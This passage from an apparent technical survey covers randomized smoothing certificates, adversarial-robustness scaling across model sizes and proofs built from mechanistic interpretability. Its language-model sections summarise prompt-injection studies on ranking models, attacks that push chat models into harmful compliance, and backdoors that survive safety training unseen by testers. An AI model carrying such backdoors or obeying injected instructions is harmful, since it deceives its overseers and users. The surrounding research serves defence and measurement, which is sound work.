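3. From the count, calculate a lower bound on p that holds with confidence 1 − α.
4. If the bound is above one half, certify the radius that the formula gives for it. Otherwise, abstain.

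If all the copies agree, this is the same calculation as for a program that passes every test. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, p is at least 0.001 to the power 1/100,000, or about 0.99993. The certified radius is then about 3.8σ.

### A different classifier

The two-unit network from the first section outputs "A" when x is within 1.5 of zero. With σ = 1, about 87% of the noisy copies of x = 0 fall in that range, so smoothing can certify a radius of about 1.1. The evaluator doesn't need to know that the network has two units or that both are unstable. But with σ = 3, only 38% of the copies fall in the range, so the smoothed classifier outputs "B" at zero, although the original outputs "A".

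The certificate therefore covers the smoothed classifier and not the network inside it. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed version and take a vote on every input. A vote without a certificate takes fairly little compute. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to classify an image from 100 noisy copies, and 65% of the answers were correct. The classifier abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close, and an attacker can cause more abstentions by altering images to make the vote closer.

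Smoothing avoids the NP-completeness of exact verification because it certifies a different classifier. Suppose a network gives the right answer everywhere near an input except at a few scattered points, which a complete verifier might take exponential time to find. Noisy copies almost never land on those points, so the points hardly affect the vote. The smoothed classifier therefore gives the right answer even there, without anyone having to find them.

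The certificates remain valid even if the base classifier is badly wrong, although the smoothed classifier will then be inaccurate or abstain. Only the noise source, the vote count and the formula have to be correct, and together these are far smaller than any useful network.

### The price of a larger radius

Certification takes much longer than a simple vote. On one graphics processor from 2018, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that certifying the 50,000 images in ImageNet's usual test set at that speed would take more than 1,500 hours. But the time is the number of copies multiplied by the time for one run of the network, so a network that takes twice as long to run takes twice as long to certify, and there is no search that might fail to finish. The effort claim therefore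 fails for smoothing if complexity means the size of the network.

The effort does grow steeply with the radius. Even if every copy agrees, the number of copies needed at α = 0.001 is roughly:

| Certified radius | Noisy copies needed |
|---|---|
| 2σ | 300 |
| 3σ | 5,100 |
| 4σ | 218,000 |
| 5σ | 24 million |
| 6σ | 7 billion |

The alternative is to use more noise, which makes images harder to recognize. On ImageNet, raising σ from 0.25 to 1 reduced the smoothed classifier's accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%.

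Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong. At α = 0.001, a batch of 10,000 certificates could contain about ten false ones. Hu and colleagues, who built the large Lipschitz-bounded networks, argue that this makes smoothing unsuitable where guarantees must be absolute, and no number of samples would change that. They also argue that greater confidence would require far more samples, which overstates the increase. If all 100,000 copies agree, reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a billion only shrinks the radius from 3.8σ to 3.5σ, and tripling the number of copies would restore it.

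### Protecting every pixel

Smoothing certifies a straight-line radius, but a defender may want to protect against small changes to every color value at once. If each of d input numbers changes by 8/255, the input moves a straight-line distance of √d × 8/255. That is about 1.7 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, and about 12 for an ImageNet image with 150,528. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agreed, certifying a radius of 12 would require a σ of about 3.2, on a scale where color values run from 0 to 1. Noise this strong would hide the picture, so the copies would not agree.

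Other kinds of noise do not solve the problem. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that the certifiable change per input shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, for any noise that is independent and identically distributed across the inputs. The straight-line radius does not shrink with d in this way. The paper considers a base classifier that depends only on the sum of all the inputs. Independent noise partly cancels out, so the sum varies by about σ√d, but an attacker who raises every input by ε raises the sum by εd. An ε of about σ/√d therefore shifts the sum about as much as the noise does.

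*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) similarly shows that, to protect every possible base classifier against a fixed change per pixel, the noise on almost every pixel must grow in proportion to √d, until it overwhelms the image. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) proves that this limit applies even to noise tailored to each input if the certificate uses only the probabilities of the answers.

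A certificate that uses more information about the base classifier might do better. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes a method that also samples from a second noise distribution. This method can certify a straight-line radius that grows as √d, the rate needed to protect every pixel.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) quotes a bound on the straight-line radius that, for Gaussian noise, stays at about 5σ at any large dimension d. The limit is easy to overstate because the bound includes a factor of 1/√d, which appears to shrink even the straight-line radius as d grows. But the other factor, the radius of a ball containing nearly all the noise, grows as σ√d, so the two effects cancel.

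Counting inputs can also exaggerate the difficulty. Cohen and colleagues found that higher-resolution images tolerate more noise. For example, repeating each pixel 16 times enlarges a 56 by 56 image to 224 by 224. Averaging each block of 16 reduces the noise by a factor of four, so σ can be four times as large for the same accuracy. The certified radius and √d both rise fourfold, so the protection per pixel is unchanged. Extra inputs make smoothing harder only when they carry detail that the classifier needs.

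### Larger models and better denoisers

Since the base classifier has to recognize noisy images, better networks should produce larger certificates. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues tested this in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), using two networks that other people had trained for other purposes. They removed the noise from each copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, and then labeled the result with an ordinary classifier. The diffusion model had 552 million parameters and the classifier had 305 million, and neither needed further training.

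At high noise levels, diffusion models tend to add details that belong to another class. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reduces the effect on the classifier by searching for noise that causes denoising errors and training the classifier on the resulting images. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at four Euclidean (L2) radii.

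| Method | Images tested | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Best result before denoising with diffusion models | Varies | 57% | 45% | 30% | 23% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 1,000 | 71% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The figures in the last row come from only 100 images and have a margin of error of about nine points, so the improvement at radius 0.5 could be chance. Part of the improvement at radius 3.0 comes from training the classifier on denoised pictures. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that this training reached 22% without the search for misleading noise.

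These accuracies are far higher than those of networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds. The best of those networks certified 22% of ImageNet at radius 1, though its certificates hold with certainty rather than high probability. Smoothing is also competitive with interval-based training on small images. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of CIFAR-10 at a straight-line radius of 0.5, after training the classifier on denoised images. That radius covers every change of up to 2.3/255 per color value, so the result can be compared with the 64.6% that De Palma's method proved at 2/255. Smoothing had an advantage in this comparison because its classifier was trained on a much larger set of images.

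Size accounts for only part of the gains. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues compared classifiers with 87 million and 36 million parameters. At radius 0.5, the larger one certified 63.0% of the images and the smaller one 55.7%. Training both on denoised images shrank the gap from 7.3 points to 1.7, so most of the original gap came from a difference in how well the networks handled denoised images.

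Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, provide better evidence that size helps. They trained a single network to replace both the denoiser and the classifier. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose with the number of parameters and the training batch size, and had not leveled off at the largest settings they tried. The method beat Carlini's by 5.3% on average and by up to 11.6% at larger radii, and took about one eighty-fifth as much computation to run. For smoothing, then, a larger network can make assurance easier to obtain, contrary to the maxim.

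### Certificates from a single run

Running a network thousands of times per image is too slow for a car or a robot. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports making certification nearly ten times as fast by treating the network as linear near each input and calculating how the noise passes through it. This makes the method less general, because the calculation depends on the network's internals.

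Park and colleagues trained a surrogate network to predict the result of the vote from the original image. The surrogate replaces up to 10,000 runs with one, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing. After about 100,000 images, it has saved as much computation as its training required.

The surrogate's prediction can be too high, so Park and colleagues correct it with a *conformal* method, which uses past errors to bound the next one with a chosen probability. They measure how much the surrogate overestimates the winning share on a set of calibration images, then subtract a safety margin from every later prediction. With 999 calibration images, the margin could be the 990th smallest error. The error on a new image from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 errors, so it exceeds the margin with a probability of at most 1%.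 The full guarantee also allows for a small chance of error in measuring the votes.

This reasoning works for a surrogate of any complexity, but only if new images come from the same source as the calibration images. Images altered by an attacker don't meet this condition. Ordinary smoothing doesn't need it, because it draws new noise for every image. The deployed system also returns the surrogate's answer, and the surrogate is an ordinary network, so an altered image might fool it even when the smoothed classifier would have been right.

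Some verification tools also use conformal methods. Kaulen and colleagues describe an option in NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, that handles larger networks and inputs than its other methods but gives only probabilistic guarantees, which apply to inputs drawn at random. If the inputs that break a property fill a billionth of the permitted region, the property does hold for 99.9% of random inputs, but that guarantee offers no protection against someone who searches for the inputs that break it. A tool that reports a property as proved on this basis is not a sound verifier.

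### Language models

A developer can apply the oldest of these methods to a language model. If 10,000 prompts drawn at random from real use produce no dangerous answers, the developer can be 99% confident that the rate of such answers is below 0.046%. A service that handles a million prompts a day could still produce up to 460 dangerous answers each day. The result assumes that somebody can recognize a dangerous answer and that users will keep asking the same kinds of questions. It does not cover people who try to provoke dangerous answers, because they do not choose their prompts at random.

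Smoothing needs a different kind of noise for text, because a word cannot change by a small amount the way a color can. Researchers have adapted the method by deleting or replacing words at random. Suppose a filter checks whether a 100-word prompt is harmful by classifying many random samples of ten words each and taking a majority vote. If an attacker replaces three of the 100 words, about 73% of the possible samples contain none of the new words, so the filter classifies them exactly as before. The attacker can therefore change at most 27% of the votes. If the filter had marked more than 77% of the samples as harmful before the attack, it will still mark a majority as harmful afterward.

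This guarantee also has a limit, whatever the size of the model. If six words are replaced, a certificate requires an original vote of about 98%. If seven are replaced, more than half of the samples contain a replaced word, so even a unanimous vote is not enough. Smaller samples would tolerate more replacements, but they would make the prompt harder to understand, just as a larger σ makes an image harder to recognize. An attacker who rephrases the whole request can replace nearly every word.

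Voting also requires answers that a program can count. A filter's verdicts are easy to count because there are only two possibilities, but two good answers to an open question rarely match word for word. To certify the answers themselves, someone would first have to define which differences matter, which again means writing a specification.

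## Whether larger models are easier or harder to attack

Researchers test the flaw claim in software by counting repaired vulnerabilities. The closest equivalent in a network is an adversarial input, but nobody can count these because a network with one usually has endless slight variations of it. Researchers instead attack many inputs and report how often the attack works. The *attack success rate* is the share of correctly answered inputs for which the attack produces a wrong answer. *Robust accuracy* is the share of all inputs that the model still gets right under attack. If the flaw claim holds for networks, larger models should have higher attack success rates and lower robust accuracy.

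### Image classifiers

Size alone gives image classifiers little protection against adversarial inputs. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes an ordinarily trained network with 36 million parameters for comparison. It classifies 94.78% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but 0.00% when an attacker can change each color value by up to 8/255.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) seems to contradict this, reporting that the attack success rate falls by 13.39 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But the attacks in that average were random changes, masks and naturally degraded images. The decline therefore shows resistance to accidental changes, which are much easier to withstand than changes an attacker has optimized.

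Adversarial training makes networks far more robust, and it works better on larger ones. In 2018 Madry and colleagues used it to train networks of several sizes to classify MNIST's handwritten digits. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) reports that, in those results, robust accuracy jumped from about 10%, no better than guessing, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at three million.

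The RobustBench table shows the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Each row below is one published training recipe, and the parameter counts are approximate. The 2020 recipe used extra real photographs, while the later ones used artificially generated images.

| Recipe | 11 million parameters | 36 million | 267 million | 415 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | 62.8% | 65.9% | – |
| March 2021 | 56.7% | 60.7% | 64.2% | 64.6% |
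| Late 2021 | 58.5% | 63.4% | 66.1% | – |
| 2023 | – | 67.3% | 70.7% | – |

Going from 36 to 267 million parameters adds about three points in every row. Between 2021 and 2023, better training recipes added four to seven points at a fixed size. The comparison is rough because a group may train its larger network on more images or for longer. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), the source of the first row, found that a deep, narrow network was more robust, by up to one point, than a shallower, wider one that took about as long to train.

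In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks with 36 to 266 million parameters. They found that the best robust accuracy grew in proportion to training computation raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the computation would raise robust accuracy from 60% to only 61.4%, and reaching 70% would take about five million times as much. The last figure is very uncertain because the exponent is rounded. With an exponent of 0.015, reaching 70% would take about 30,000 times as much.

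Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied the size of the network (6 to 316 million parameters), the number of generated training images and their quality. They fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images and E is the loss that remains however large both become. With perfect training images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024.

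The formula also showed that earlier teams had trained networks too large for the amount of computation they used. A 79-million-parameter network trained on more images reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for a 267-million-parameter network trained with the same computation. A larger training run then set a record of 73.71%.

Part of the remaining error comes from the specification. Three members of Bartoldson's team and the model GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that the record network got wrong. They could not reliably recognize the original object in 727 of them, and some clearly showed something else. A network that is robust at 8/255 must still give the original answer for these images. If people classified all the other images correctly, their accuracy would average about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. The sample of people is tiny, but it suggests that perfect robustness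 at this radius would be undesirable even if it were achievable.

The leaderboard has changed little since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard's 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks and found none from later than 2024. It also found that robust networks have lower standard accuracy than ordinary networks of the same or similar design, by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

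### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke offer a mathematical reason why robust networks need to be large. Suppose a network has to fit n training examples, each with d input numbers. Fitting them at all takes roughly n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. Fitting them smoothly, so that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output, takes roughly n × d. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

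- The network has p parameters, none of them astronomically large, and a small change to the parameters makes only a small change to the function.
- The inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*. This means that if a function has Lipschitz constant L, its output on a random input almost always lies within a few multiples of L/√d of its average. Bell-curve noise has this property, as do points spread evenly over a sphere. Mixtures of such distributions are also allowed.
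- The labels contain noise, with variance σ², that nobody could predict from the inputs.

If the network's mean squared error on the training examples is below σ² by at least ε, it has partly memorized the noise. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least about

(ε/σ) × √(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors.

The core of the proof assumes that the labels are random, each 1 or −1. By isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L gives nearly the same output almost everywhere, so it rarely produces both labels. The chance that it fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains only about e^p functions that differ noticeably. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to L ≥ √(nd/p).

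MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. With 60,000 parameters, the bound on L is about √784 = 28, leaving out the noise factor. With 47 million, it falls to 1. The bound is nearly the best possible, because Bubeck and Sellke describe a smooth function with n(d + 1) parameters that fits all the training data by storing every example and putting a small bump at each one.

This contradicts Saltzer and Schroeder's maxim to keep the design small, because under these assumptions a small network that fits noisy data must be sensitive to small changes in some inputs. The steady gains from width in Lipschitz-bounded networks, described in the section on certified training, are also evidence against keeping networks small.

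However, size is only a necessary condition under the law. Adding a billion units with zero weights to a fragile network gives it many more parameters but leaves its adversarial inputs unchanged. The function with a bump at each example is smooth but useless on new images, where it mostly outputs zero. The Lipschitz constant also measures a function's steepest slope, which may occur far from any input that matters. Finally, the law does not apply to a network that stops training before it memorizes noise.

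The law's prediction for real images is too loose to test. Bubeck and Sellke emphasize that applying the law to them involves guesswork. Pixels depend on one another, so the effective dimension d is smaller than the pixel count. For MNIST, they assume a d between 15 and 150, which gives one to ten million parameters, the right order of magnitude for Madry's results. For ImageNet, they suggest 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than any robust network had. But this assumes a d in the thousands, and one estimate they cite is about 40, which would reduce the requirement to roughly 600 million. They also count 14 million images, whereas the version of ImageNet most researchers train on has 1.3 million.

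Other researchers have since revisited the law's assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to other kinds of inputs, and *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses networks with parameters of any size. The original law is about fitting numerical values, and *The Price of Robustness* (2026) develops a related result for classifiers.

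### Language models of different sizes

The evidence on language models is less consistent. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) turned two families of models into text classifiers. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text. The Qwen2.5 models ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The main attack added a few tokens to a text and kept changing them to push the model toward the wrong answer.

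Without adversarial training, the effect of size depended on the task. On movie reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words. The trend was clear only for the Qwen2.5 chat models, which had been through safety training. Larger ones more reliably kept refusing harmful requests under attack.

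Attacks that give the model instructions often work better on larger models. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that rank search results, using documents with instructions hidden in them. In the Gemma-3 family, vulnerability rose almost steadily with size. The Qwen-3 family was irregular, and in one setting its smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, was the most vulnerable, at 99.9%. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that score the quality of answers. Inserted sentences fooled the larger models more often, but the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust across attacks.

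Larger models can also learn backdoors, hidden behaviors that a secret trigger activates, more reliably. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), researchers planted backdoors in models that write hardware designs. The trigger worked 79% of the time at 0.5 billion parameters and 94% at 14 billion. A defense that filters the request reduced the trigger's success rate to below 10% at every size.

The evidence from pictures containing misleading text is weaker. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) compared three sizes of Qwen3.5 and found that the most vulnerable model was one of the two larger ones in seven of ten settings, but chance alone would produce six or seven. *RedPhys* (2026) found a modest improvement on tasks about the physical world between 9 and 122 billion parameters in the same family.

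Much of this variation is plausibly because larger models are better at understanding and following text, including an attacker's. That skill makes hidden instructions more effective, but not strings of meaningless tokens. If so, the flaw claim is partly right for language models, because new abilities bring new ways to misuse them. But these studies give no evidence that weaknesses multiply faster than size. Parameters often increase more than tenfold, while attack success rises or falls by a few percentage points to tens of points.

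### What attack and defense cost

A larger model may take more computation to attack even if the attack still succeeds. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters under attacks meant to make them comply with harmful requests. Attacking a larger model took more computation, but its resistance did not necessarily improve to match, and the benefit of size varied with the attack. Some of the extra computation comes from running the model itself, since the largest takes about 14 times as much computation to run as the smallest.

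In Howe and colleagues' experiments, five rounds of adversarial training, each with new attacks, cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more computation overall because each example took more computation to process.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalyzed the Pythia results for models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. The reanalysis measured how steeply the computation needed to bring attack success to 10% or below grows with model size. Canale registered the method before looking at the outcomes.

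| Task | Cost grows as size to the power | 95% interval | Extra cost of a tenfold larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42–0.78 | 4.0 times |
| Movie reviews | 0.35 | 0.15–0.54 | 2.2 times |
| Password matching | 0.40 | 0.24–0.55 | 2.5 times |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19–0.78 | 3.1 times |

The compute used for the original training grows in proportion to size in this family, so defense takes a shrinking share of the compute. For spam, the share fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The true exponents may be higher, because Howe and colleagues gave small models more rounds of training against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably inflated the compute spent on those models. Four of the sizes shared the same recipe, but with so few, the exponent could be anywhere from −0.37 to 0.87.

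Attackers can also use more computation. Howe and colleagues plotted the computation needed to succeed on 2% of inputs against the computation used for defense, both on logarithmic scales. The slope was below 1 at every model size, so if both sides double their computation, the attacker gains. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who uses four times as much computation forces the attacker to use only twice as much. Larger models shifted the lines in the defender's favor, and if this continues, attacking could eventually require more computation than defending, but this extrapolates well beyond the sizes they tested.

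The attacker's and defender's compute budgets are also hard to compare, because a defender spends compute once per model and an attacker spends it on each input. In one spam experiment, an attack that used a millionth of the model's original training compute succeeded half the time. Adversarial training that used as much compute as ten such attacks reduced the success rate to under 10%. That is a good use of compute for a spam filter, which faces many attackers, but someone who wants a dangerous answer from a chatbot may need to succeed only once.

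### More computation per answer

A developer can also use more computation when the model answers, by letting it reason for longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, without adversarial training for the tasks. In many cases the attack success rate fell toward zero as the models reasoned for longer, though there were important exceptions.

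*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open models. But when an attacker could see the intermediate reasoning, longer reasoning consistently made models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that model size does not explain the difference. Longer reasoning uses more computation per answer with the same parameters, so this is another case in which more complexity can help or hurt, depending on what the attacker can access.

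### Surviving attacks and having a proof

All these figures depend on which attacks the researchers tried. Croce and colleagues show this in the instructions for their software, using the same network and 50 images throughout. The network gets 92% right without an attack and 58% under a basic one. A better attack lowers this to 54%, and adding another lowers it to 52%.

MeanSparse modifies a network after training to make it more robust. Bunzel gives one MeanSparse network the highest score, 75.28% under a standard set of four attacks. Croce and colleagues' leaderboard lists the same network at 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the unmodified network with the same design. A second MeanSparse network also ranks below its unmodified counterpart, at 68.94% against 71.07%. The leaderboard reports the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, so a stronger attack probably explains why the first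 network scores lower there than in Bunzel. If so, much of the apparent gain from MeanSparse came from making the standard attacks less effective.

Such cases are common enough that the leaderboard normally excludes several kinds of defense, including those that add randomness. Croce and colleagues explain that these defenses often obstruct the usual attacks without making the network much more robust. They make an exception for defenses with a proof of robustness, such as randomized smoothing.

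Language models that survive one kind of attack may also fail against another. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models against random tokens, then tested them with the stronger, optimized attack. According to Canale's analysis, that attack still succeeded at least 15% of the time on every task and at every model size. Training against optimized tokens at the very end of a text gave larger models some protection against tokens near the end, but no model of any size was reliably protected against tokens at the beginning.

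Canale planted the same backdoor in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, then trained them to behave safely. When the training included the secret trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every size. Without the trigger, 4,096 examples failed to remove it from four of the five models. The setup may have made the backdoor unusually persistent, because the safety training could not edit the parameters that held it. Still, a defender who didn't know the trigger would see the model behave well on every test and have no way of knowing that the backdoor was there. Anderson described the same problem for tiger teams that fail to break into a system.

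A network's true robust accuracy is at most its accuracy under attack and at least the accuracy a verifier can prove. For De Palma's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, those limits were 41.6% and zero. More parameters may widen this gap. They raise accuracy under attack by a few points, and in two of Kaulen's three comparisons, the verifier left more images undecided when the network was wider.

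## Whether understanding a network shortens its proof

The verifiers and certificates described so far work even if nobody knows why a network gives its answers. That seems to be some evidence against Schneier's other claim, that people can't secure what they don't understand, but these methods mostly cover a small region of inputs at a time or, like smoothing, replace the network with a different classifier. A guarantee about all of a network's inputs is harder to get, and understanding the network might help people prove one. Understanding helps in software, where the people who prove a program correct usually know why it should work.

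Nobody starts with such knowledge of a trained network. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to recover it by studying a network's parameters and internal activity until they can describe the algorithm it has learned. If Schneier is right, a better description should allow a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested whether understanding a network shortens its proof, using a task with an exact specification. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention layer and about 8,300 parameters, and their average accuracy over all possible lists is 99.92%. The researchers wanted to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy with as little computation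 as possible.

The simplest proof runs the network on every list. There are 64⁴ lists, or about 16.8 million, and running them all takes roughly 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works. But each extra number in a list makes 64 times as many lists to check. With 20 numbers there are 64²⁰ lists, or about 10³⁶, and running them all would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. A computer that performs a billion billion operations per second would need about 10¹⁹ years.

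To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks solve the task. An attention layer gives each number in the list a weight and outputs a weighted average of what it reads. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller, so the largest number gets about 200,000 times the weight of a number ten smaller. The layer then copies whatever dominates the average to the output, and the order of the list hardly matters.

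### Proofs that use the mechanism

One shortcut relies mainly on the averaging. Take the list 9, 40, 17, 23. The last number is treated separately because the network gives its answer at that position. The 9 and the 17 can pull the answer away from 40 only through their share of the average, and a mixture of the two can't pull it further than the worse one alone. Suppose the network answers 40 for every list that ends in 23, contains a 40 and has only 40s, 23s and 9s, and also for every such list with 17s in place of the 9s. Then it must answer 40 for the original list too. The proof therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers. If it also assumes the worst possible order, fewer than 300,000 cases remain, and their number grows only in proportion to the length of the list.

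A second shortcut uses the learned mechanism more fully. The network gives almost no weight to numbers well below the largest, so the proof assumes that each of them does as much harm as the worst of them could.

Gross and colleagues combined such shortcuts into 102 proof strategies. They ran these on all 151 networks and reused them on another 604, most of which read longer lists. For each strategy, a theorem written by hand guarantees that the calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. A mistaken account of the mechanism can therefore weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false. (The proofs do assume exact arithmetic, which real computers only approximate.)

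The table shows the average guaranteed accuracy for four of the strategies. Each row after the first adds a shortcut to the row above.

| Proof | Operations, 4 numbers | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations, 20 numbers | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2¹⁴⁸ | Not feasible |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |
| Treat small numbers alike | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |
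| Bound the attention scores without computing them all | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2²⁴ | 32.2% |

A little understanding of the network removed most of the computation its proof required. For lists of four, the first shortcut reduced that computation by a factor of about four million and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The second reduced it by only another factor of 16 and lowered the guarantee by 25 points. The guarantee of 32.2% for lists of 20 is barely informative, because a network that always answered 63 would be right for 27% of them.

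Comparing proofs that need about the same amount of computation shows more clearly what understanding contributes. The 70.2% guarantee depends on a trick that works because some quantities inside the network barely vary with one of their inputs. Without the trick, the guarantee drops to 34.9% for about the same amount of computation. The guarantees also tended to be tighter for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely.

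But across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding gave looser guarantees. Gross and colleagues explain that a compressed description of a network usually leaves something out, and a proof has to assume the worst about whatever is missing. They measured understanding by counting the numbers that a proof still has to check one by one. Checking every list leaves about 2³⁰, one score for each of 64 answers on each list, while the shorter proofs leave between 2¹² and 2¹⁴. By this measure, shorter proofs used more understanding, but this is weak evidence that understanding shortens proofs, since a proof with fewer numbers to check tends to be shorter anyway.

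### Errors without structure

The main obstacle was noise. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the strongest pattern in the result, that larger numbers score higher, is about 620 times as strong as the next. Once the researchers removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, what remained looked random. In the network they studied most closely, this noise is too small to matter much. It changes the difference between two scores by less than 1.85, while raising a number by one raises its score by about 7.

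Proving this with little computation is difficult. The figure of 1.85 comes from multiplying the four remainders together, which the shortest proofs are designed to avoid. Bounding each matrix separately and multiplying the bounds gives 43, as much as the difference in score between two numbers six apart. A quicker way of bounding each matrix gives 2,732, more than six times the difference in score between 0 and 63, so a proof that used it would guarantee almost nothing. The best method that avoided the full multiplication reached 5.7.

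The remainders mostly cancel, but a proof has to show that they must, and for random-looking numbers there may be no shorter way to show this than to do the calculation. Gross and colleagues suspect this is common in neural networks.

The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how the error can build up. If a layer can stretch differences by a factor of K and the explanation adds a new error e, then

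error after the layer ≤ K × error before the layer + e.

With K = 2 and e = 0.01, the bound is about 10 after ten layers and more than 10 million after thirty. With K = 1, as in the Lipschitz-bounded networks discussed earlier, it is only 0.3 after thirty layers. Designing a network to limit its sensitivity might therefore also make explanations of it more useful in proofs.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* also addresses the labor of writing a new proof for each network and task. It uses a *crosscoder*, a tool that learns to break a network's activity at many layers into a shared set of features, and describes how to turn those features into a proof automatically. The researchers applied this method to a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. The guarantee for the whole model was vacuous, meaning it ruled nothing out. The method gave an informative guarantee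 only within a single layer.

Part of the error arises when several features affect the same unit. Penalizing this during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 80%, while increasing the crosscoder's reconstruction error by only 20%. The trade-off looked similar in models across three orders of magnitude in size, so the tool seems to work on larger models, although the proofs do not yet.

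### Proofs as tests of explanations

A proof can also show that an explanation is incomplete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement that has the same effect. Five objects can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 pairs to check. Other researchers had already published two different explanations of how such networks work.

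To test an explanation, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues built an idealized network that follows it exactly and bounded how far the real network's scores could be from the idealized ones. Wherever the idealized network's margin for the right answer is larger than this bound, the real network must also be right. Under their new explanation, the idealized network treats all pairs symmetrically, so one run is enough to check it.

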